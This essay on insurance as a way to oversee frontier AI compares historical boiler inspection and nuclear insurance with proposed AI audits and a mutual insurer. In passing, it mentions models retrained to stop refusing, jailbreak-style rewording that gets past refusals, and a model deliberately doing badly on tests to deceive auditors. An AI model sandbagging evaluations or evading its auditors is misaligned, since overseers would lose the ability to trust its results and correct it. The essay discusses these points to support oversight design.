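# Expertise and Model Access Insurers Would Need to Inspect Frontier AI

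## How Hartford Steam Boiler inspected boilers, and what there is to inspect in a frontier model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Before taking on part of the risk from such a model, an insurer must decide whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions, a process called underwriting. Insurers underwrite many ordinary risks using application forms and past claims, but in the nineteenth century they sent engineers to inspect steam boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, still in business as HSB, did this on a larger scale than any other American insurer of its time. Its history raises the question of whether insurers could do the same for AI. They would need both something to inspect and evaluators, meaning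 people or organisations that test AI models or examine a developer's safeguards and practices for risk.

### An insurer that spent more on inspection than on losses

Boiler insurance began in England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but paid nothing when one burst, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for American actuaries from about 1916. In 1859 another English company combined inspection with insurance. Hartford Steam Boiler brought the combination to the United States on 30 June 1866 and had no American competitor for seventeen years.

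Hartford Steam Boiler's (HSB's) account of its origins is publicity, but it sets out the founders' reasoning. It traces the company to the Polytechnic Club, a group of young Hartford businessmen who met from 1857 to discuss science, in a decade when American boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days. The members saw payment for losses as secondary to inspection. They argued that inspection would make boilers safer, that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection, and that the insurer's promise to pay would serve as a guarantee of the inspector's work.

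Insurers' spending supports that order of priorities. Fitch reports that around 1916 inspection took about half of all premium income, and nearly all of that went on the wages and travel of what he calls expert mechanics. *Boiler and Machinery Insurance*, by Smith, gives later figures for all shareholder-owned insurers admitted in New York. From 1937 to 1941 they earned $38.2 million in boiler premiums, spent 41.3 per cent of it on inspection and paid or set aside 12.3 per cent for losses. For turbines, engines and other machinery, the same insurers spent less on inspection (18.1 per cent) than on losses (27.2 per cent). Neither writer separates Hartford from its rivals. The low boiler losses could mean that inspection worked or that boilers had become safer for other reasons, and these totals do not show which.

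Inspection shaped the price as well. At its founding Hartford charged between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, with a minimum of $30 a year. By 1916 Fitch preferred a formula that priced inspection separately:

Premium = (25N + L) + (2M + 0.10NM)

N is the number of boilers, M the insurance in thousands of dollars, and L an adjustment for the district, since inspectors spent more time travelling in the thinly settled South or West. The first bracket pays for inspection, commissions and administration, and the second for losses. For two boilers insured for $10,000, the first bracket comes to $50 (before L) and the second to $22. The premium on a small policy could easily fail to cover the cost of the visits. In Sanborn (1894), *Laclede F. B. Manuf'g Co. v. Hartford S.B. Insp. & Ins. Co*, a federal appeal over a burst boiler in St. Louis, the customer's president testified that a Hartford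 inspector had complained that he could not afford to come every few months for the money, and had suggested that the firm raise its insurance to $30,000. Its earlier policy had been for $10,000.

### The inspectors and their visits

Hartford published its inspectors' monthly totals, which show how fast the work grew. The first row below comes from Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869), the second from an 1871 company report preserved in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, and the third from the January 1890 issue of the company's journal, *The Locomotive*.

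| Month | Visits | Boilers examined | Examined inside | Defects | Dangerous defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1869 | 180 | 332 | 84 | 226 | 26 |
| January 1871 | 522 | 1,030 | 363 | 431 | 163 |
| November 1889 | 4,914 | 9,204 | 3,552 | 8,746 | 681 |

In 1889 the inspectors reported 105,187 defects, called 8,420 of them dangerous, and condemned 478 boilers. They made nearly 200 visits per working day in November, which would have needed roughly a hundred inspectors if each made two visits a day. The company listed a dozen chief inspectors across fourteen offices from New York to San Francisco.

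The inspectors learned partly from the journal. Its issues for early 1890 explain how to arrange the pipes of a heating system, how to calculate the area of a segment of a circle with a rule simple enough to memorize, and how far the end of a tank should bulge for its diameter. HSB states that its inspectors are now trained and tested, hold certificates from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, and complete more than 500,000 inspections a year.

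The inspector checked the outside of the boiler for leaks, cracked plates and bad brickwork, and checked the water gauge, pressure gauge and safety valve. Where he could, he also examined the inside for scale, corrosion and loose bracing. The internal examination mattered most. In one boiler inspected in February 1869, corrosion had thinned the plates so much that the inspector's hammer went straight through. The company pointed out to Scientific American that state and city laws required only a hydraulic test, which puts the boiler under water pressure to see whether it holds but takes no account of scale or internal corrosion. It had found many boilers in this condition in places where the law already required yearly inspections. Even so, only about a quarter of the boilers it examined in February 1869 had an internal examination, and by November 1889 the share was still under two-fifths.

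The owner received a written report. A report that Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) sent to the City of Fort Worth, Texas, covers two boilers in a few lines. The inspector found no scale, corrosion or pitting inside and no leaks outside. The bracing was sound, the seams showed no signs of distress, and the fittings were in working order. The inspector visited on 11 October, and the company sent the letter eight days later.

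### What followed from a bad report

Hartford inspected boilers before insuring them, and in 1869 it claimed to have accepted only those in good repair. The owners of the four boilers it condemned that February were already replacing them. Its policies also set conditions for boilers already insured, which Seaman (1912) summarised in *Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection & Ins. v. Pabst Brewing Co*, a federal appeal over one of these policies. Hartford could inspect at its option, and once it found a defect that affected safety and notified the owner, the insurance became void unless the owner stopped using the boiler until he had repaired it. Cover also lapsed if anyone loaded the safety valve beyond the weight that Hartford's inspector had approved. A policy of the American Steam Boiler Insurance Company, the rival that appeared in 1883, gave inspectors access at all reasonable times and ample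 facilities for a thorough examination. Smith records that by the 1940s the standard policy let any representative of the insurer suspend cover immediately by written notice, with a refund of premium for the period of suspension.

An inspector could therefore make it very expensive to keep a dangerous boiler running, although he had no power to shut it down. In some places he also had public authority. Under one statute, Philadelphia's chief inspector accepted certificates from private insurers. In *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co* (1883), a case about a child killed by a boiler explosion, the federal Circuit Court in Pennsylvania held that an insurer with this role was liable for a negligent inspection and a false certificate.

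The system sometimes failed, as the Pabst case shows. In 1907 the brewery installed six water-tube boilers of an unusual design in Milwaukee. Hartford inspected them during installation and regularly afterwards, most recently in September 1909. On 25 October three of them exploded, killing a man and causing $97,500 of damage. The steel drums had torn along the rivets of a reinforcing strip, a special feature of the design. The policy limit, the most Hartford would pay in total, was $150,000, with a cap of $50,000 for any one explosion. Judge Seaman ruled that three boilers bursting in quick succession counted as one explosion.

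It is hard to tell from the national record how much safer inspection made American boilers. Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881), and 180 explosions and 304 deaths in 1889. Both totals include boilers that no insurer had ever seen, and the 1889 total counts each boiler in a multiple explosion separately. Fitch argued that inspection brought a declining loss ratio and that any substantial cut in inspection spending risked a disproportionate rise in losses. He worked in the trade, but he also had ten years of Hartford's defect reports as evidence, which listed nearly 1.7 million defects, 184,240 of them dangerous.

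### Three conditions behind the boiler model

The arrangement depended first on engineers who understood boilers, though their understanding was far from complete. In February 1890 Hartford Steam Boiler compared two rules for the strength of flat, unbraced tank ends with the results of bursting some. The rule of Rankine, a leading authority, predicted that one end would fail at 43 pounds per square inch, and a boiler-shop foreman's rule predicted 270. It failed at 280. The journal called knowledge of the subject very meagre and advised its readers to avoid flat ends. An insurer could work with partial theory because anyone could burst a tank end and measure the result, and because most boilers resembled ones that inspectors had already seen, although there was little experience with the type used in Milwaukee. Hartford turned its experience into written specifications, which Brennan, in *One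 Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, dates to 1888 and which the boiler makers' own association adopted.

The second condition was physical entry. An inspector had to enter the boiler room, and for the internal examination someone had to take the boiler out of service and empty it, so the owner lost working time. Owners agreed to these visits in advance, as part of the insurance contract.

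The third condition, which boiler insurers seldom had to discuss, was that owners had little to hide from the inspector. A brewery's boiler was a purchased machine that held no brewing secrets, so an inspector who crawled through it learned nothing a competitor would pay for. Hartford published totals of the defects it found without naming the plants. Resistance to inspection, when it arose, tended to be about someone's reputation. In 1871 an inspector found sediment eight inches deep in a boiler, so hard that he needed a hammer and chisel. The engineer in charge claimed to have cleaned the boiler three days earlier and objected to a further examination. HackerNoon's reprint presents this as a typical case of an owner who trusted everything to his engineer. The owner himself had reason to want the inspection, since he stood to lose the building.

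### What a frontier developer holds

A frontier model is a computer program with many billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through the program while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers and alter it, for instance by training it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights, but most of the leading ones keep them on servers they own or rent and sell only the use of the model.

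The training data consists of web pages, books, computer code, licensed collections, and examples and ratings that people wrote to shape the model's behaviour. The developer holds it and rarely describes it in detail. An insurer might want to see it, for example, to judge how likely a copyright holder is to sue.

Internal test results are the developer's records of evaluations, incidents and near misses, including unpublished ones. Developers usually release a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, often called a system card, but they choose what goes into it. For an underwriter, the internal records are the closest equivalent to a plant's repair log. They may also be the documents a developer would least want someone suing it to obtain.

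Safeguards are measures meant to keep a capable model from causing losses. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others surround it, including filters that screen questions and answers, monitoring of customers' accounts, limits on what the model may do on a computer unsupervised, and security against theft of the weights. Much of this consists of staff following procedures, so an evaluator has to talk to people and read logs as well as test software.

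An evaluator's access to the model itself is described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds, for example, a version of the model without its filters, the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or permission to train it further through the developer's systems. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and modify the model's internals, including its weights and the calculations it performs to produce an answer. Researchers have since divided this range into numbered access levels. None of the three terms covers documents, so an evaluator could have white-box access without seeing any incident reports.

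Black-box testing resembles the hydraulic test that Hartford thought insufficient, since both test from the outside and watch for failure. But the AI test shows less. A boiler that held at 100 pounds could withstand that pressure at least that day, whereas a model that refuses a dangerous request in one wording may comply with it in another. White-box access does not solve this problem the way climbing into a boiler did. An inspector whose hammer went through a plate knew at once that the boiler was bad, but nobody can yet judge a model's safety that directly from its weights.

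The other two conditions also change. Inspectors no longer have to travel, because a developer can give them remote access to its systems. But they could do far more harm than a boiler inspector, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the product itself. Developers also have a lot to hide, since competitors would like to see their methods and claimants their records.

Three positions have formed on what insurers should or will do about this. The first is that an insurer should employ its own evaluators, as Hartford employed its inspectors, and make cover depend on what they find. The second is that independent auditors should examine the developers, and insurers should use the findings to set prices and conditions. The third is that insurers will not inspect frontier models closely, and will protect themselves with exclusions, low policy limits and higher prices.

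## The case for an insurer with its own AI evaluators

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the fullest argument for an insurer that would examine frontier developers itself. Cristian Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), one of several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk and to provide dedicated cover. His employer would gain if insurance played a larger part in governing AI. In a later essay, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout adds that he finished the research before he joined AIUC. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the research, not AIUC.

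Insurance could make AI less safe through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He compares an insured firm with one that faces only liability law, market pressure and its own self-interest. If those already make the firm careful enough, an insurer has little to correct. Trout thinks frontier developers are far from careful enough under those pressures alone. They are racing for a very large market, and much of the benefit of one developer's safety research goes to its competitors. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the rest. He also suspects the company most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger.

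This shows only that there is room for improvement. In his account, whether an insurer would achieve any depends on its type, how much it stands to lose and how many rivals it has.

### Why a specialised insurer would look more closely

An insurer that serves one industry can hire people who know that industry and keep them busy. Trout notes that even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. He expects the most from mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, because the policyholders benefit directly when losses fall, know one another's business well enough to spot bad practice, and can put pressure on a careless member. According to Trout, nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals, but these cases do not show how often mutuals fail.

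Large policy limits matter because a close examination is expensive whatever the sum insured, as Hartford found with its small policies. Examining a frontier model would take far more work than examining a boiler. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million.

An insurer also has to study the causes of a rare catastrophe before covering it. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies, waiting for claims and adjusting their prices, but the first claim from a catastrophe might ruin them. Trout finds some support in research on pollution insurance. Insurance seems to have made firms more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills or leaking storage tanks, though it sometimes seems to have made them less careful about frequent, minor pollution. The benefit depends on insurers knowing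 that they cover the catastrophe, and they often prefer to exclude it.

Competition can also discourage inspection. Suppose an insurer spends heavily on evaluators, finds a weakness in a developer's safeguards and persuades the developer to fix it. A rival that spent nothing can then offer the safer developer a lower premium. A single insurer covering the few leading developers would not lose its investment this way, and what its evaluators learned at one company would help them at the next. Trout cites research showing that monopoly insurers of Swiss housing invested more in preventing losses.

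### A narrow mandate, and who would supply the cover

Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear on its own. He proposes a law requiring a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, and he thinks a broader law would achieve little.

| | Mandate Trout favours | Mandate he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | A few frontier developers | Many developers and the businesses that deploy their models |
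| Risks | Named catastrophes | A wide range of harms, including small, frequent ones |
| Minimum cover | About $2 billion or more | About $100 million |
| Exclusions | None for infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic risks from AI agents | Many |
| Eligible insurers | Financially strong ones, excluding captives | Almost any, including captives |

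A captive is an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, and a developer could use one to meet the requirement without giving an outsider access. To pass the financial test, an insurer would need a high rating, such as A or above, from an agency like AM Best. Trout wants insurers to meet this standard so that they can resist pressure to charge too little.

He expects the existing market to fail at this size, and the design relies on that, because developers would then have to create an insurer or have one created for them. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few of them might cover a few hundred million dollars for a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects a shortage of sellers much beyond $500 million. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, although nobody quoted him a price for that amount.

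Trout prefers a mutual, which would return surpluses to its members and could borrow engineers from them. If the developers failed to agree on one, the government could compel ordinary insurers to offer the cover together through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which each insurer takes a share of the risk. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent losses, but still to do better than any other arrangement. Either body would probably have no competitors.

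In the 2025 article, the mandate comes first, and the threat of a compulsory pool gives developers a reason to form a mutual. In the 2026 essay, the government first signals that it will not challenge a mutual, and turns to a mandate and a pool only if the mutual fails to form. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of American antitrust law, though a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. Starting with a voluntary mutual fits poorly with his own diagnosis, because if the most reckless developer is the one that most underestimates its risk, it also has the least reason to join voluntarily.

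The mutual would also have conflicts of interest. Trout wants developers to lend it engineers because, as he acknowledges, they employ nearly all the relevant experts. But an engineer on loan from one developer might examine a competitor's model, and the companies being examined would own the insurer. Trout responds that no single policyholder would control the board. That protects the evaluators from one developer seeking lenient treatment, but it offers less protection if all the developers would prefer a lenient inspector.

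### What American Nuclear Insurers inspects

Trout's main precedent is commercial nuclear power. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for an accident and set up a way to pay victims within that limit (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of American insurance and reinsurance companies, provides the private part of the cover. It is the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the country, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*.

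Trout treats ANI as a case of government forcing insurers to offer cover, but Seth Breitmaier, ANI's director of specialty risk engineering, says insurers came together to pool their resources and support a new industry (*The Atomic Effect*, a 2026 podcast from the insurance broker WTW). Either way, the pool started with far less than the $2 billion Trout sets as a minimum for AI. American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us* gives a maximum policy limit of $140 million shortly before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to the American Nuclear Society, large reactors have had to carry $500 million of this cover since January 2024, which is a quarter of Trout's minimum.

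ANI employs its own experts. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*, its engineering department includes engineers, people with experience running nuclear plants, and health physicists, who are specialists in radiation protection. They inspect reactors, review planned modifications and unusual events, and write guidance for policyholders.

The insurer's right of access is broad. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) includes in its regulations a model liability policy that it would accept. The policy lets the insurers inspect the facility and examine the owner's books and records "at any time", so far as they relate to the insurance. If an insurer's representative believes a condition is unduly dangerous, he may ask the owner to correct it without delay. If the owner does not comply, the representative may suspend the cover by notifying the owner, anyone else responsible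 for the danger, and the Commission. The suspension begins at midnight at the end of the Commission's next business day after it receives the notice, and lasts until the insurers confirm in writing that the condition has been corrected. ANI's current contracts may differ in detail.

This is a stronger version of what Hartford could do. A brewery that lost its boiler insurance could carry on at its own expense, but the law requires the operator of a large reactor to have financial protection. The regulator would learn of both the danger and the gap in cover from the notice.

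Breitmaier told WTW that ANI inspects sites to make claims less likely and to make sure it can defend them. For the policy that covers the public, the engineers look at how the site monitors its discharges and groundwater, handles and ships radioactive material, prevents fires and prepares for emergencies. For the policy that covers contract workers, they look mainly at radiation protection, including training, contamination control and how each worker's dose is measured. Many of these records serve both purposes. For example, a dose record can reveal a bad practice and, years later, help show that a worker's illness did not come from the plant.

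### How the findings affect the premium

ANI's underwriters consider population density when they rate a site, and they may charge more if it is next to something valuable, such as a data centre. The engineers' findings enter through a separate Engineering Rating Factor, which ANI determines during its inspections, according to Trout. Breitmaier says that if a site does not deal properly with natural hazards, for example, ANI may change its factor, and therefore its premium, or decline to insure it. He does not say how much each finding counts or how large the adjustment is, so it is hard to tell how strongly the factor rewards a well-run plant.

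A refund scheme complicates the incentive. About three-quarters of each liability premium goes into a reserve that ANI can spend only on losses and the cost of handling them. Ten years later ANI returns a portion. The formulas in the model policy reduce to this:

Refund to a site = R × p / T

R is the money left in the industry's reserve after losses and earlier refunds, p is what the site paid into the reserve in the year being refunded, and T is what the industry paid in during that year and the next nine. If the industry paid in $1 billion over the ten years and $800 million remains, a site that paid in $1 million in the first year gets $800,000 back. The industry's total refund for a year cannot exceed what it paid in for that year.

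The refund therefore depends on losses at all the insured plants, which gives each owner some reason to care how other plants are run. Although insurers own ANI, its policyholders share gains much as members of a mutual would. The second layer of cover gives owners another reason to care about other plants. If an accident costs more than the first $500 million, the owners of all participating reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, and the layer now totals just over $16 billion. But the refund also weakens the rating factor. A site that pays extra because of a poor inspection puts more into the reserve, so if losses stay low, it recovers part of the penalty through a larger refund ten years later.

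### Confidential reviews and the industry's mutual

ANI supplements its own inspections with the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's monitoring and inspection body. INPO keeps its reviews of individual plants confidential, but at least some of its work reaches ANI. Breitmaier said that in judging whether a new operator is ready, ANI first follows the NRC's assessment and then looks at INPO's work "when available". ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes the insurer's inspections as independent but also mentions open communication with both bodies to avoid duplicated effort.

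Neither account gives the terms of the exchange, such as whether ANI receives complete reviews or only summaries, whether it needs the plant's consent, and whether a bad review affects the rating factor. For AI, these details would matter more than the fact of cooperation, because a developer would want to know exactly what the insurer could read before deciding whether to be candid with a reviewer.

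Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that plant operators formed, covers other nuclear risks. It has also employed engineers, including the host of the WTW podcast, who worked there on preventing property losses. Trout presents NEIL as the example for an AI mutual to follow, but he does not describe how it inspects. His detailed evidence concerns ANI, which is the kind of insurer he ranks second.

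### How far nuclear power resembles frontier AI

A nuclear operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff review the plant's design and inspect the plant. ANI describes its own inspections as a supplement to the Commission's and INPO's. No American agency licenses frontier models. Trout welcomes a Californian law that requires major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government, but an insurer would still have to check whether those safeguards work. Its evaluators would therefore have to do much of the regulator's work as well as ANI's.

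They would also have to work much faster. Breitmaier describes ANI as a small team and says it takes years of effort to get a plant ready. A site with old contamination can take months to review, and unfamiliar technology takes longer. This pace works for ANI because a reactor changes little once it is running, and some designs described as new revive types ANI insured decades ago. An AI developer may release several models in the time one such review takes. Between releases, it can change the risk in an afternoon by loosening a filter or giving a model access to more tools.

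Trout accepts that the pace is a serious problem. He replies that AI has one large advantage over nuclear power, because testers can cheaply attack a live model to find its failures (red-teaming), while nobody can stress-test a working reactor in the same way. He also notes that cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously. This is a good answer to the problem of collecting information quickly, but it is weaker on interpreting that information. A scan can show that a customer is missing a security control, and insurers already know that this is dangerous. Red-teaming results are harder to interpret, because a model's past refusals guarantee little about its future behavior, and the test does not show how much damage a failure would cause.

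If the evaluators cannot tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one, Trout offers two fallbacks. The insurer could refuse cover to any developer without certain safeguards, though someone would still have to check them. It could also set premiums by the scale of a developer's business, which would at least make rapid expansion more expensive. Those premiums could be based on sales figures, so this option supports compulsory insurance but gives the insurer little reason to employ evaluators.

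The nuclear record does not show whether inspectors could make such distinctions. Trout reports that by the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious reactor incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate is impressive given how little data they had, but it is an industry average. Insurers pay evaluators to rank one plant against another, which is a different skill.

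Trout also gives insurers part of the credit for a fall of more than 90 per cent in critical safety incidents at American plants. They may deserve some, but Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, describes nuclear insurance as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. Since the regulator and INPO also inspected every large plant, the overall decline cannot show what the insurers' inspections contributed.

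### The risk of being sued for a bad inspection

If an insurer examines a model closely but misses a dangerous fault that later causes harm, the victims may sue the insurer for negligent inspection, a risk that a less involved insurer avoids. Hartford faced such a claim in the Bradley case of 1883, though its inspector also had public authority. Trout reports a broader point from the legal scholar Kyle Logue, that courts can hold insurers liable when they undertake serious work to reduce a policyholder's risk, which can discourage them from doing that work.

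For catastrophic AI risks, potential liability could strongly deter insurers from sending evaluators. The policy limit caps what the insurer owes under its contract with the developer, but it would not ordinarily cap damages for the insurer's own negligence. An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit might face claims for much more because it had sent evaluators. It would be harder to blame if it had relied on a questionnaire.

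Trout replies that the law could channel liability, making the developer alone legally responsible for specified harms. Victims could then not sue the insurer over a poor inspection. Nuclear insurance achieves something similar by contract. The model policy insures almost anyone who becomes legally responsible for nuclear damage from the site, so a claim against a contractor draws on the same cover as a claim against the operator.

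Trout also favours no-fault liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. He compares it to the American workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which clearly made employers liable for injuries. Insurers' inspectors and safety engineers then worked to prevent injuries, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though he credits better technology as well as better practice.

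No-fault liability would reduce a danger Trout sees in his own proposal, but it would not solve the problem Logue raises. Under ordinary negligence law, courts often judge a company by its industry's standards, so a single insurer covering every developer could keep claims down by keeping those standards low. No-fault liability would make that less of a concern, but it alone would not stop victims from suing the evaluators too. Victims would have strong reason to do so if their losses exceeded both the policy limit and the developer's assets. Only exclusive liability would protect the insurer in that case. Legislators would have to grant it in advance, which would take away a legal remedy against evaluators who did their work badly.

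## The case for independent auditors whose findings insurers use

An insurer could avoid some of that liability, and the cost of a permanent staff, by leaving the examination to independent auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the most detailed plan for this. The auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The developer would show them confidential information under secure conditions. Insurers, investors, customers and governments could then rely on the auditors' conclusions, much as a bank relies on an accountant's opinion when it lends to a company.

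The paper has 48 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Some work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models. Two, including Trout, work for AIUC.

The authors expect audits to help insurers in two ways. An insurer covering a frontier developer would get verified, standardised information to set a price. An insurer covering a business that builds on the developer's model could offer better terms if auditors had examined that model. Without such information, an underwriter cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and has to charge them similar prices. The careful ones then have the least reason to buy, a problem known as adverse selection.

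However, Brundage and colleagues expect less from insurance than Trout does in his own work. They think it will mostly help with operational risks from using AI systems, and they describe the risks from developing frontier models as fundamentally uncertain. Trout, by contrast, wants compulsory insurance for catastrophes.

### Why the auditors would examine the company

The results of a model test can be correct and still give a false picture of the developer, partly because a developer has many models. Besides its main product, it may have unreleased research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may test a different configuration from the one customers use, because developers can change filters and tools quickly.

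A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by taking many steps and using other software. Conversely, strong controls can keep a dangerous model fairly safe. A developer might also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, and the service's filters would not stop someone who stole the weights from misusing the model.

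The auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. They would ask what the hardware is doing, because unexplained computing could mean the company is training an undisclosed model. They would also ask who can stop a release and whether staff cut corners. This scope suits insurers because a liability policy normally insures a company. The insurer would have to pay for harm from an obscure internal tool as well as from the main product, unless the policy excluded that tool.

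### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how well the developer performs, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors examine one system. They query several versions of the model, with and without its filters, and look for dangerous abilities such as writing working attack code. They also see some internal documents and interview a few key staff, but largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They can find glaring failures, but would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a written policy that nobody follows. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at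 this level.

At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, the auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They have grey-box access and can remove all safeguards. They see records of past incidents and release decisions, part of the training data, and samples of the training and testing logs. They repeat some of the company's own tests, check that customers are using the model being audited, and interview staff in several departments. This can expose negligence and selective reporting of good results. The auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not deceiving them.

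At AAL-3, or high assurance, the auditors may examine any system or decision and have white-box access to every model. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and use the company's computing records to look for runs it has not disclosed. They verify every important safety claim directly. The audit still depends on their monitoring equipment working and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent.

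AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for a developer that may be trying hard to deceive its auditors. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers receive rewards for reporting hidden computing. The level is based on arms control, and the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Its auditors rely on almost nothing the company tells them, though they could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

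The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. They made the forecasts in the last column in January 2026.

| Level | Length of audit | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
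| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. Practice seems to lag behind these recommendations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes still lacked "genuinely independent audits". It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

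AAL-2 might be enough for much ordinary liability insurance, since it can detect negligence, which many liability claims allege. An insurer also has some protection against deception that other users of an audit lack, because it can often refuse to pay a policyholder that lied to get cover. But refusing to pay would not help the victims of a catastrophe, who might then find that the developer had no valid insurance.

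### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

The main difficulty is proving that nothing important is missing. An employee could switch off a safety feature, or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave little trace. To rule out a secret model, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power, which is technically hard. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors will eventually have to consider deception by AI systems as well as by staff, since a model might deliberately do badly on a test.

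Auditors at these levels would also have to notice important changes almost as soon as they happened. This would require automatic monitoring, which nobody has yet built for a frontier developer. It would also require agreement, which does not exist, on which changes are large enough to call for a new examination.

The third obstacle is secrecy, because the information auditors need most is often what the developer most needs to protect. Some techniques let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but developers and evaluators have so far tried them only on small systems outside commercial use. According to the paper, carefully vetted auditors working inside the company could make up for some of the missing technology in early AAL-3 trials, but probably not on a large scale.

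### What changes if the insurer commissions the audit

An insurer might learn little from even a thorough audit. Under the proposal, the full report would go to the developer's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Outsiders, including insurers, would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The developer could also fix problems before the auditors published anything, which is good for safety but would hide useful information from an underwriter. A developer with no serious faults might receive much the same summary as one that had repaired twenty the week before.

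An insurer that commissioned the audit could demand the full report as a condition of cover. It could match the audit's questions to the policy, so that auditors spent little time on excluded harms, and could send the auditors back after an incident. The insurer would also choose the auditor, so the developer could not shop for a lenient one.

However, commissioning the audit might expose the insurer to the liability it had hoped to avoid. Victims could argue that it chose a bad auditor or ignored a warning in the report. Auditors would face claims too, possibly from a developer angry about a bad result. Auditors usually have much less money than insurers or developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that they would refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone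 to sue.

### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropists and AI developers provide most of the money for outside assessments. When the developer pays, the auditor has a reason to please it. Barring fees that depend on the result helps only a little, because the auditor may still want to be rehired and given access to the next model. In finance, the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients.

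Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it pays more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent, and there may not be that many developers willing to pay for deep audits. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher for AI, and suggest that auditors could also take on other work to reduce their dependence.

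If insurers paid the auditors, the auditors would face much less pressure to favor the developer. An insurer that underestimates a risk charges too little and may lose money, so it should want accurate findings. But it wants an accurate estimate of its own losses, which can be very different from the harm to society.

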